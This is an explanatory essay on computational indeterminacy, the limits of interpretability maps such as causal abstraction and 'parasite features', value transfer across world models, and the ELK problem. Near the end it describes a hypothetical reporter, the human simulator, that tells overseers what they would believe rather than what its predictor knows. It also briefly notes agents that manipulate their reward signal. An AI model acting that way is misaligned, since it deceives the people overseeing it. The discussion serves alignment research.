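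Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, distinguish this case from the exchange of labels. They call indeterminacy functional when we can group a system's physical states in several ways, and interpretative when we can read the same groups as standing for different things. A slide rule has the interpretative kind. It physically adds two lengths, but users read the result as a product because the scale is logarithmic. Fresco and colleagues leave open whether these are really different kinds, and cover both with one definition: a system is *multiply specifiable* if a single table of its physical inputs and outputs allows two labellings that are not logically equivalent. They add that we can't choose that table freely, because it is a scientific hypothesis about the system. Without this condition, Putnam's triviality argument about the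 rock would apply again.

The dividing line has to be the same throughout a system, so four of Shagrir's gates in a row are either four ANDs or four ORs, and we can't read them as alternating. But he has a second gate, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one input is low, and middle otherwise. This gate is an AND with either dividing line. If we alternate the two gates, the row computes AND, AND, AND, AND with the line at 5 volts, and AND, OR, AND, OR with the line at 2.5 volts. He concludes that with enough such gates, a single machine could run a very complex automaton and, at the same time, a second automaton with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory.

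One of the gates he proposes for this doesn't work. It is supposed to be an XOR gate when only high counts as 1, and a NAND gate when middle counts as 1 too. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are 7 volts (high) and 3 volts (middle). Under the XOR reading they are 1 and 0, so the output must be high, but under the NAND reading they are both 1, so the output must be low. Three levels can represent only three of the four possible pairs of bits, so they can't carry two independent computations.

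A fourth level solves the problem. If the levels are numbered 1 to 4, one map can assign the bit 1 to levels 3 and 4 while the other assigns it to levels 2 and 4. Every pair of bits then has its own level, so a suitable gate can perform any two operations at once, and the second map needs only a couple of extra comparisons. Shagrir's general claim therefore seems right, but it is less surprising than it looks. A wire with four levels can carry as much information as two ordinary wires, so a machine that runs two unrelated programs in this way has the physical capacity for both.

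### Two minds in one machine

Shagrir uses these machines to argue against computational sufficiency, the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind. If that view is correct, engineers could in principle build a machine that runs two such programs on the same gates and so has two minds. They could also make it run one program twice, in different states. With both inputs at 3 volts, for example, his second gate takes inputs 0, 0 to output 0 under one map and inputs 1, 1 to output 1 under the other. One mind might then see the wall in front of the machine as red all over while the other sees it as blue all over, and neither need know about the other.

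Shagrir doesn't claim that brains are like this, and he agrees with Chalmers that an arbitrary object is very unlikely to run even one program of this complexity. Chalmers says that a powerful computer running two AI programs at once might have two minds, and he doesn't find this troubling. Shagrir does, because the additional minds would be deluded about their surroundings and would have no effect on what the machine does. He thinks this weakens the idea that a science of the mind could rest on computation.

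Chalmers's comparison works well for the four-level machine, because the hardware does the work of two computers. Exchanging every label in an ordinary computer is different because it requires no extra hardware, but it doesn't obviously produce a second mind either. A program and its dual have the same pattern of causes and differ only in the names of the states, so anyone who thinks minds depend on causal organisation can say there is one mind with two descriptions. In the terms Papayannopoulos and colleagues use, there is no functional difference between the AND and OR readings.

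### Stoica's crowd of minds

Stoica argues that an ordinary computer has far more than two readings. Suppose a program keeps its n input bits in memory, and the computer contains a clock that never repeats a value. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs then leads to its own sequence of states, and no two sequences meet. We can therefore swap them, counting the states that follow input 7 as those that follow input 3, and vice versa. This relabelling respects the transition rule, so it is a symmetry in the sense defined above, and all the strong conditionals still hold. He infers that a computer working on one input is equally working on all the others, and can't think of a number unambiguously.

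In his demonstration, two friends want to share six coins worth 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 25 cents. The program gives each coin a plus sign if it goes to one friend and a minus sign if it goes to the other, then adds the signed values. A total of 0 means the division is fair. He runs the program only on the division in which one friend gets everything, where the total is 60. He then applies a matrix that turns the final state of this run into the final state for any other division. For example, if a 5 and the 25 go to the other friend, the matrix subtracts twice their combined value of 30 from 60 and gives 0, so that division is fair.

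Stoica anticipates the objection that the matrix merely undoes the first run and then performs the calculation for the new division. He agrees that the two are equivalent, but answers that he applies the matrix in a single operation. This doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, because the matrix contains the coins' values and applying it means adding up the values of the coins that change hands. For more elaborate programs, he describes the key as "very large and very difficult to compute". It is very large only if we write it as a list, since a short program can do the same job by reading the input from memory, altering it and running the original program on the result. This is a simulating map, and it fails the same comparison as the clock's map, because applying it takes as long as running the original program on the new input without the computer.

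A few of his alternative readings need only simple maps. If the friends swap all their coins, the total only changes sign, so the map takes almost no computation however many coins there are. If a single coin moves, the map takes one subtraction. A computer that has added up a thousand coins has therefore done nearly all the computation for the thousand neighbouring divisions that differ by one coin, though these are a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000 possible divisions. Programs in which one altered digit affects every later step, such as primality tests, have few such neighbours.

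Stoica then argues that the human mind isn't a computation. If it were, he says, your brain would also be running minds with every other possible set of beliefs. Nearly all of those sets would be incoherent, such as one that includes living on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. Your own beliefs are reasonably consistent, which would be very unlikely if you were one of these minds picked at random. Using Bayes' theorem, he concludes that someone who initially gave the computational theory a probability of one half should lower it to almost zero.

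The calculation depends on counting every reinterpretation equally. If we allow only short and fast maps, or halve a map's weight with each extra bit, an incoherent mind carries significant weight only if a simple relabelling produces it. He gives no reason to expect many such relabellings. His argument seems effective against someone who combines computational sufficiency with the simple mapping account, but that person already had to accept that rocks have minds.

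Stoica would probably answer that any such limit conflicts with computer science. A universal machine can simulate machines organised quite differently from itself, and he takes this to show that we can't restrict how we interpret a computer's states. This may be a problem for the requirement that each component have its own region, but not for a limit on complexity, because the encodings that let one universal machine simulate another are short and quick to compute. The same is true of his everyday examples, such as the usual code for negative numbers, error-correcting codes, and encryption when one has the key.

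### What could choose between equally simple maps

Joe Dewhurst, a philosopher who defends the mechanistic account, would avoid the choice by identifying computations physically, without logical labels. On his view, the gate that opened this section computes the physical table itself, with its particular voltages, rather than AND or OR. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, and so would two electrical AND gates if one worked at 0 to 10 volts and the other at 50 to 100 volts. An AND gate and an OR gate with the same table of voltages would compute the same function.

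One could keep the three-level table but drop the voltages, so that a hydraulic gate with three pressures would also qualify. Anything that implements the three-level table also implements AND and OR, so this gives a single answer for Shagrir's gate only if we add that the simpler tables don't count. That rule would be awkward for ordinary computers, because their circuits also behave in more detailed ways than 0s and 1s describe, and we still say that they compute with 0s and 1s.

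Other philosophers look at what the gate is connected to. Suppose its output drives a robot's arm. If the arm moves whenever the output is above 2.5 volts, it moves when at least one input is at the middle level or higher, so it is natural to call the gate an OR gate. If the arm moves only above 5 volts, the gate looks like an AND gate. Piccinini appeals to this kind of immediate context. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* defends the use of more distant functions where needed and the claim that there is no actual computation outside a functional context.

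Shagrir doubts that this works in general. The arm might move slowly at the middle level and quickly at the high one, and we would have to decide whether slow movement counts as movement. If we insisted on one specific physical output, a robot with metal arms could never run the same program as a human being. In his view, the gate *implements* both AND and OR but typically *computes* only one of them, and which one depends on the content of its states, meaning what they represent. Sprevak also appeals to content.

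If this answer is right, explaining what mental states represent by what the brain computes would be circular. The answer also depends on content being a real feature of the brain. The philosopher Frances Egan regards content as a gloss that theorists put on a computational theory. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she reports Shagrir's objection that if content settles which computation a system performs, then on her view computational descriptions must be partly a gloss too.

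A locust neuron shows how a component's surroundings can determine which computation it performs, without anyone interpreting it. The neuron helps the insect escape approaching objects, and it combines a signal about an object's apparent size with one about its speed. The signals are added where they meet. Taken alone, that point could be adding two numbers or, if the signals stand for logarithms, multiplying them. Fabrizio Gabbiani's group found evidence that earlier parts of the neuron compress the signals roughly logarithmically and that a later part exponentiates the sum, so the neuron as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues think the meeting point by itself remains ambiguous, and that another circuit could in principle use it for addition. They speculate that brains may often reuse the same tissue for different computations.

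They also concede that the surroundings may be as ambiguous as the part they surround. In that case we learn only that the part computes one function *if* the rest computes another. The adder shows this problem in its simplest form. If we exchange the labels on its wires but read its display in the usual way, the display shows 5 where our labels give 10, so we can reject the exchange. If we also exchange the labels in the keyboard and the display driver, every internal transition is consistent again. We can then tell the two maps apart only by the shape of the figure on the screen and the fact that people use that shape for five. An arm that pushes something, or a locust that jumps, can serve the same purpose as the screen, but only if we keep the interpretation of the movement fixed while we vary the labels.

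## Measured triviality: matching algorithms to neural networks

Nobody can record every molecule of a wall or put a waterfall into a chosen state, so the triviality arguments have mostly remained thought experiments. Artificial neural networks make real experiments possible. Such a network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before. A researcher can read every activation exactly, overwrite any of them and let the remaining layers run. The interpretation map can be a second network of any size, so researchers can measure how well an algorithm fits a network as the map becomes more complicated.

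The results matter to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the algorithms that networks have learned. Many of them rely on *causal abstraction*, a theory that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out in 2019 and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm in this sense if changing something in the network affects the output in the same way as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

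### Swapping the value of a variable

Suppose a network receives four shapes and must answer yes if the first pair and the last pair both match, or if neither does. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (L) and whether the last pair matches (R), then answers yes if L and R are the same. For circle, circle, square, star, L is yes and R is no, so the answer is no. For circle, square, star, star, L is no and R is yes, so the answer is also no. But if we run the algorithm on the first input and replace L with its value from the second, L and R are both no, and the answer becomes yes.

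To test the network for the same effect, we need to know where it stores L. An *alignment map* converts a layer's activations into a new list of the same length, and we reserve some of the numbers in that list for L. The map is one-to-one, so we can also convert a new list back into activations. We run the network on both inputs up to this layer and convert both sets of activations. We then copy the numbers for L from the second list into the first, convert the result back into activations and run the remaining layers. The network passes if it now outputs yes. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the percentage of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network outputs the algorithm's answer.

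Geiger and colleagues train the map with a method called distributed alignment search. It adjusts the map, but not the network, so that as many swaps as possible succeed on a set of training pairs. They then measure the map's accuracy on other pairs.

This test requires more than strong conditionals. Chalmers's tape satisfied those even though its states never affected the output, but in this test a swap must change the output whenever the algorithm's answer changes.

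### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Researchers usually allow only linear alignment maps, which multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any one-to-one map is allowed, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

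1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
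5. The network already solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The paper also proves that a transformer, the usual design for language models, meets the second condition with probability 1 when its weights are still random, assuming activations are exact real numbers. The third condition can fail for language models with very large vocabularies, though apparently this is rare.

A case with four inputs shows how the proof works. Suppose the map translates the activations for input 1 into the pair (1, 1), those for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on. We reserve the first number for L and leave the second as the spare. Either number alone identifies the input, so it also fixes the value of L and of everything else the algorithm computes. If we copy the first number from input 3 into the pair for input 2, we get (3, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it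 translates back into. We choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give with L from input 3 and everything else from input 2. Once we do this for all twelve mixed pairs, every swap succeeds.

The same method works for infinitely many inputs. Small changes to the activations don't alter the answer, so each answer has a continuum of settings that produce it. The mixed lists, like the inputs, are countable, so they can't use up all the settings for any answer. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof builds the map one layer at a time.

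The second condition makes each layer an input memory in Chalmers's sense. The map puts a complete record of the input into every number, much as Chalmers let every region copy all the others. His records grew explosively, but a single exact real number can hold a record of any length. Actual computers store an activation in perhaps 16 bits, which can distinguish at most 65,536 values, so strictly the proof doesn't apply to them when there are more inputs than that.

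The theorem therefore resembles Putnam's weaker result, that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same behaviour. Interventions don't prevent this, because an unrestricted map determines what each swap does to the activations. Whoever fills in the twelve entries has to run the algorithm to find the right answers, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer. Written as a list, this lookup map has n² − n entries for n inputs, or 999,000 for a thousand inputs.

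### How much complexity the maps needed

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a numerical version of the shapes task, in which each "shape" is a list of four numbers. They trained a network with three layers of sixteen neurons until it was right more than 99% of the time, then tried to match three algorithms to it. One computes L and R in separate steps. Another computes only L before working out the answer. The third copies the first shape, then does everything else in a single step.

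They compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable needs its own group of neurons, much like Chalmers's distinct regions. The linear maps were rotations and reflections, which let a variable spread over many neurons as long as it lies along fixed directions. The nonlinear maps were small reversible networks, which are more powerful with more layers or neurons.

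The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the two algorithms that compute L fitted well in the early layers and much worse in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so whether the third layer appears to keep L and R in an accessible form depends on the choice of map.

The algorithm that copies the first shape stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question. Further tests suggested that the activations did contain the first shape, but that the nonlinear map was too small to use it. This seems plausible because the network made its comparison before the swap, so the map may have to compare the new first shape with the old second one itself. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists here too, but it may need to be much larger.

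Even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about matching shapes, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on the first layer. As training went on, simpler maps also gradually became more accurate.

Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia, a family of language models, on a task called indirect object identification. Given "Tom and Ana went out for lunch, and Ana passed the salt to", a model should continue with "Tom". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person passing the salt was named first or second, and the algorithm answers with the other name. If we swap in the value from a sentence where that person was named first, the answer should change from Tom to Ana.

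The experiment used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Only the two larger models ever learn the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, the algorithm matched all four perfectly while their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these random models because they don't meet its fifth condition. Presumably the map extracts the names and their order from the activations, computes the answer, and sets activations that make the rest of the model output it.

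The two small models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training their activations concentrate in a few directions, making it harder for the map to extract the necessary information. This fits the idea that a powerful map relies on the network to preserve the input but hardly at all to compute anything.

In the largest model, the result at each stage of training depended on how complex the map was:

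| Alignment map | Random weights | During training | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Near perfect | Near perfect throughout | Near perfect |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Near perfect | A dip at step 1,000 | Near perfect |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Lower | Rises | Perfect |
| Linear | Lower | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy | Near perfect |

The model begins to solve the task at about step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, training makes almost no difference to the score, so a high score isn't evidence of what the model has learned. The score does seem to be some evidence when the map is linear, because it rises roughly as the model improves. This is the earlier comparison between doing a task with and without a physical system, with an untrained network in place of no system.

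The linear scores aren't entirely reliable either, since they are sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues think this means that a linear map may also learn part of the task. They are inclined to think that the model stores this variable linearly, but say they can't justify this formally. Banning all nonlinear maps would also be a problem, because other researchers have found recurrent networks that store sequences in a nonlinear code. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss what a network really does, but there is no principle for deciding how much more complex a map may be.

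### New inputs and older controls

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the particular examples at hand instead of a general pattern. They also tested their trained maps for overfitting. The maps in the main experiments worked on sentences that were not in the training data, so they did more than fit the training examples. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new inputs should play a crucial part in judging an alignment.

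This requirement excludes lookup maps, which have no entry for an input outside their list. But it doesn't exclude simulating maps, because a map that has learned a general rule can apply it to new inputs. In the shapes task, the inputs are lists of real numbers, so test inputs rarely repeat training inputs, yet more than 80% of swaps still succeeded in a network with random weights. A map has probably memorised something if it fails on new names, but it may still be performing the computation attributed to the network even if it succeeds on new inputs.

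Interpretability researchers had a similar debate about *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a fact from a layer's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A powerful probe may learn to compute the fact instead of reading it from the activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which measure how well the same kind of probe can memorise arbitrary labels. If it does as well on those as on the real labels, we can infer little about the network from its success. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting how accuracy trades off against complexity, and Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed evaluating probes by minimum description length, which counts a probe's complexity as well as its errors.

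None of these proposals settled how complex a probe may be. Causal abstraction appeared to avoid the question because it tests whether the network *uses* some information, whereas a probe tests only whether the information is there. Sutter and colleagues' experiments raise the same question about alignment maps. In 2024, Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied control tasks, one of the earlier remedies for probes, to causal abstraction.

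### Simple maps that make false connections

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple linear maps can also produce false matches, although all these remedies are based on the assumption that false matches come from complicated maps. Such a match needs a direction in the activations that registers some feature of the input and an unrelated direction that steers the output. The map combines the two, so swapping the feature appears to control the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

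Suppose a language model has two activations, x and y. The value of x is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and no later part of the model uses it. The sign of y determines the next verb, "are" if positive and "is" if negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (x, y) = (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

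Suppose an absurd algorithm outputs *is* if the subject is a man and *are* if it is a woman. The alignment map turns (x, y) into (x, y − x) and assigns the first number to gender. The man becomes (−1, 0) and the woman becomes (1, −2). Replacing the man's first number with the woman's gives (1, 0), which translates back to x = 1 and y = 1, so the model outputs *are*. The opposite swap gives (−1, −2), which translates back to x = −1 and y = −3, so the model outputs *is*. Both outputs match the algorithm's predictions, but gender never affects the verb in the model. The connection between them exists only in the map.

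In general, let h be the list of activations for the sentence we change and h′ the list for the sentence we copy from. Swapping one number under a linear map has the effect

> h → h + (r · (h′ − h)) w,

where r is the direction the map reads from, w is the direction it writes to, and r · w = 1. In our example r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference. If it uses the direction halfway between x and y, it moves y by only half the difference in x. That takes the man's y from −1 to 0, which isn't enough. But if the genders were at −2 and +2, y would reach +1 and the verb would change.

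The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection if each group is compact and the groups are far enough apart, compared with the distance the activations must move to change the output. Under a stricter version of the condition, the same holds for rotations. The proof also seems to assume that the network gives the algorithm's answer when we swap nothing. In our example, a swap between two women changes nothing, so the model still outputs "is" although the algorithm's answer is "are".

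In their experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates all the activations, then applies a linear map to two of the resulting numbers and swaps one of them. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences to make the subject's gender control the verb, and to change nothing when both subjects had the same gender. They tested it on 50 other pairs. In a billion-parameter Pythia model, the swaps strongly affected the verb, more than they did with a rotation alone.

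They repeated the experiment with two other models. Their score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the predicted verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the more flexible map scored 2.83 in its best layer and a rotation scored 2.03, or factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the two scored about the same, at 2.46 and 2.53, or a factor of roughly 12. English verbs don't agree with gender, so these rotations presumably made false connections too.

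### Whether a model carries the one

Nobody would propose that gender controls verbs, so this false match is unlikely to mislead anyone. Researchers had taken the paper's other case seriously. To add 38 and 45, we add 8 and 5, write 3, carry 1 and get 83. According to a benchmark of interpretability problems, a language model might use a carry variable too. If it does, replacing the variable's value with its value from 21 + 14, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 83 to 73. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but researchers had failed to find the carry variable with rotations.

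The more flexible map apparently finds the carry. After training on 34,400 pairs, it changes the model's answers by 10, as the algorithm predicts. To look for signs that the match was false, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activations to many points in the plane that the map uses and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the model's answers changed only along the other. When the researchers applied the same kind of map to a real dependency, the agreement in number between subject and verb, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs.

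They also removed the plane from the activations altogether. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. So the plane seems to matter little for addition. This isn't conclusive, because the drop is slightly larger than for random planes, and other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

The strongest evidence comes from training the map to make a carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. The model surely has no rule that adds 7 to a sum whenever there is a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that it has a rule that adds 10. This test works like a control task for alignment maps. It does not show whether the model has a real carry variable somewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

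These maps generalise to new inputs. The authors also gave Llama short reviews such as "The meal was excellent and pleasant" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map so that the topic, food or entertainment, would control the answer. When they tested it on reviews in which all the topic words and adjectives were new, a swap still made the predicted sentiment about 37 times as likely relative to the other. The model probably represents all food words along a similar direction, so a map that picks out this direction works for new ones too.

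Limiting a map's length and running time doesn't help either, since the map for gender and verbs is neither longer nor slower than the one for real agreement. We could still require a map to be weaker than the computation it interprets, but the algorithm "woman, so *are*" has only one step, which even the simplest map can supply.

### What a swap can establish

Interpretability researchers disagree about when such a match is false. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which a map combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive but changes the output when researchers activate it. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't show that a match is false.

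*Parasite Features* avoids this reply by defining the fault differently. Both directions may be active in ordinary use, but the match is false because the network doesn't connect them. The paper explains only informally what makes two directions causally unrelated. The signs it offers are that the features are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other steers the output. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but carrying and the tens digit are obviously related, so the case for addition depends on the further tests.

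The difficulty is that a swap shows how the network behaves in a state the researcher has constructed, and the network may never connect the feature to the output in that way by itself. Satchel Grant and colleagues distinguish between harmless departures from a network's usual activations and departures that activate pathways it doesn't normally use. A check for unusual activations won't catch every false match, because the gender swap may produce activations that the model often has for ordinary plural subjects.

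Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that matching an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for implementing it. They ask instead whether two networks work in the same way, without naming the algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter to the task, then check whether each variant's activations are closer to its original's than to the other network's. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If the variants are no closer to their originals than to the other network, the two networks count as working in the same way.

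They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made a hundred networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same method scored high, pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01.

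On the task with Tom and Ana, comparisons within the Pythia and GPT-2 families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, while comparisons between the families averaged 0.13. This fits earlier studies, which found that the two families solve the task with different internal parts. So linear maps let us distinguish networks that give the same answers, while unrestricted maps don't. But Sun and Toneva's test might also separate two networks that run the same algorithm if one stores its variables in a nonlinear code.

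## Carrying values from one world model to another

De Blanc uses a map, which we can call a bridge, to carry utilities from an old world model to a new one. The bridge re-describes the new model's states as states of the old one, much as an alignment map re-describes a network's activations. A model's ontology is the set of states and objects it allows for, and de Blanc calls the moment when an agent needs a bridge an ontological crisis.

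He gives the example of an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its old model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. A quantum model has no clearly defined atoms at its basic level and may not include them at all, so the agent can't score any state of the new model until it has a rule for which states count as warm.

One way around the problem is to give the agent a goal that concerns only its sensor readings, because these stay the same when its world model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, for example, always tries to maximise the numbers arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about what happens in the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

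### Matching the predictions of two models

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on x and the previous state. For each x, a table Tˣ holds these probabilities. The model then produces a sensor reading, and a table A holds the probability of each reading in each new state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

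The bridge φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution. A second map, ψ, goes from old states to new ones. Together they should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

> ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ ψ ≈ T₀ˣ for every action x,
>
> A₀ φ ≈ A₁ and A₁ ψ ≈ A₀.

The first condition means that we can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, acting there and translating back. The simple mapping account has a similar requirement, but only for transitions that actually occur. De Blanc's conditions cover every state and every action, so they resemble strong conditionals.

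He measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and infinite when the approximation rules out something that can happen. The best pair of maps has the lowest total divergence.

His test case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and it can move left or right. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. It often got stuck, but the best of ten runs produced this bridge:

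| New cell | 1 (left end) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about half each | 3 | 4 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, which agrees with common sense. De Blanc allows that one could argue, with some stretching, for stopping a step short, because the corridor is longer than expected. If the goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, the same bridge would give the new cell 2 a utility of 1 and the new cell 3 about a half, which seems reasonable for a place the old model didn't contain. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computing for large models.

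### How little an unrestricted bridge carries over

Without conditions like these, the old values place almost no constraint on the new ones. Let U be the old utility function, and let V be any assignment of old utility values to the new states. For each new state y, the value V(y) is one that U gives to at least one old state. Choose such an old state and call it g(y). Then

> U(g(y)) = V(y) for every new state y.

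So for any V, some bridge g produces it. We can get all 32 ways of assigning a 0 or a 1 to each of the five cells from the agent's original goal. To make the agent want only the middle cell, we map the middle cell to the old right end and the other four to the old left end.

If bridges may use probabilities, as de Blanc's do, the new utilities need not be among the old ones. Suppose the old utilities run from 0 to 1. A bridge that sends a new state to the best old state with probability v, and otherwise to the worst, gives the new state a utility of v. We can rescale and shift any utility function on finitely many states so that its values lie between 0 and 1, without changing the agent's choices. So the agent can end up with any preferences, as long as it wasn't indifferent to everything before. This argument has the same form as Newman's objection to Russell.

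### What matching predictions excludes

If each new cell maps to a single old cell, the corridor has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible bridges. The sensor readings alone rule out all but eight. Each end of the new corridor must map to the same end of the old one, while each of the three cells in between can map to either of the old middle cells. All eight bridges give the same utilities, so in this example the sensor readings are enough to determine the agent's values. The transitions determine only how the middle cells correspond.

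Matching is less decisive when the sensors don't show what the agent cares about. Suppose the sensor reports only "end" or "not an end", so the corridor looks the same from both directions. If the commands "left" and "right" mean the same in both models, the transitions still distinguish the ends, because "right" moves the agent at one end but not at the other. De Blanc assumes the commands keep their meaning, since he treats the agent's actions and readings as fixed features of its body. He leaves open what to do when somebody replaces its motors or sensors.

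If the motors are new, the bridge also has to pair the new commands with the old ones. Reflecting the best bridge maps each new cell to the mirror image of the old cell it mapped to before, and pairs the new "right" with the old "left". Although the reflected bridge sends the agent to the other end of the corridor, it gets exactly the same score, because every probability in the comparison stays the same. It is also about as short and as quick as the original, like the equally complex relabellings that turn an AND gate into an OR gate.

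Two of de Blanc's requirements conflict here. The bridge must depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states, and it must pair states one to one when the two models are identical apart from names. Nothing in the structure of this corridor distinguishes its ends, so a bridge that depends only on structure has to map each end to both old ends with equal probability. That mapping is not one to one, and it leaves the agent with no preference between the ends. Some further fact has to break the tie, such as which end the agent started from.

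### Short bridges and quick ones

A limit on the length of a bridge excludes more bridges when the models are larger. Suppose the old corridor has a thousand cells and the new one has a million. A bridge that lists an old cell for every new one takes about 10 million bits, while the rule "divide the cell number by a thousand and round up" takes perhaps a hundred. If the old utility function has only the values 0 and 1, there are 2^1,000,000 ways to assign them to the new cells. Fewer than 2^1,001 bridges have 1,000 bits or less, so a 1,000-bit limit allows less than a fraction 2^(−998,999) of these assignments.

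Some of the remaining bridges are very bad. "Send every new state to the best old state" is among the shortest, and an agent that used it would be satisfied with anything. Limiting how much computing a bridge can do doesn't exclude this one, since it does hardly any. Requiring predictions to match does exclude it, because the agent's sensors don't always report that the agent is at the right end.

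Such a limit does help against a bridge that simulates the old model. Suppose each state of the new model includes a log of the agent's moves. The bridge runs the old model on those moves and outputs the resulting old state. If the agent starts at the left end of the short corridor and moves right three times, the old model puts it at the right end, so the bridge gives its position a utility of 1, even though the agent is actually in the fourth of five cells. Because the bridge uses only the log from the new model, discovering the fifth cell has no effect on what the agent wants.

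For a log of a million moves, this bridge runs the old model for a million steps, while translating a cell number takes one division. De Blanc's criterion also rejects the bridge in the corridor, because the sensor reads "neither end" where the bridge outputs "right end". That check works only while the sensor readings contradict the old model.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, translates from the predictor's model of the world to ours by reading the predictor's internal state and answering questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

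*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* models the predictor and the humans as reasoning with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which. The desired reporter, the *direct translator*, works out each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the humans might have a variable for the diamond's location with the values "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports the matching category.

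The *human simulator* takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor, applies the humans' reasoning to them, and reports what a person who saw the video would believe. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and leaves no other trace, the direct translator reports a theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and both reporters answer all of those correctly. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

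A limit on length can favor the simulator over the translator, even though the simulator has to contain the entire human model and the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's length grows as more layers of physics separate the two models, from rigid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields. If the predictor's model is different enough from the human one, the simulator is shorter.

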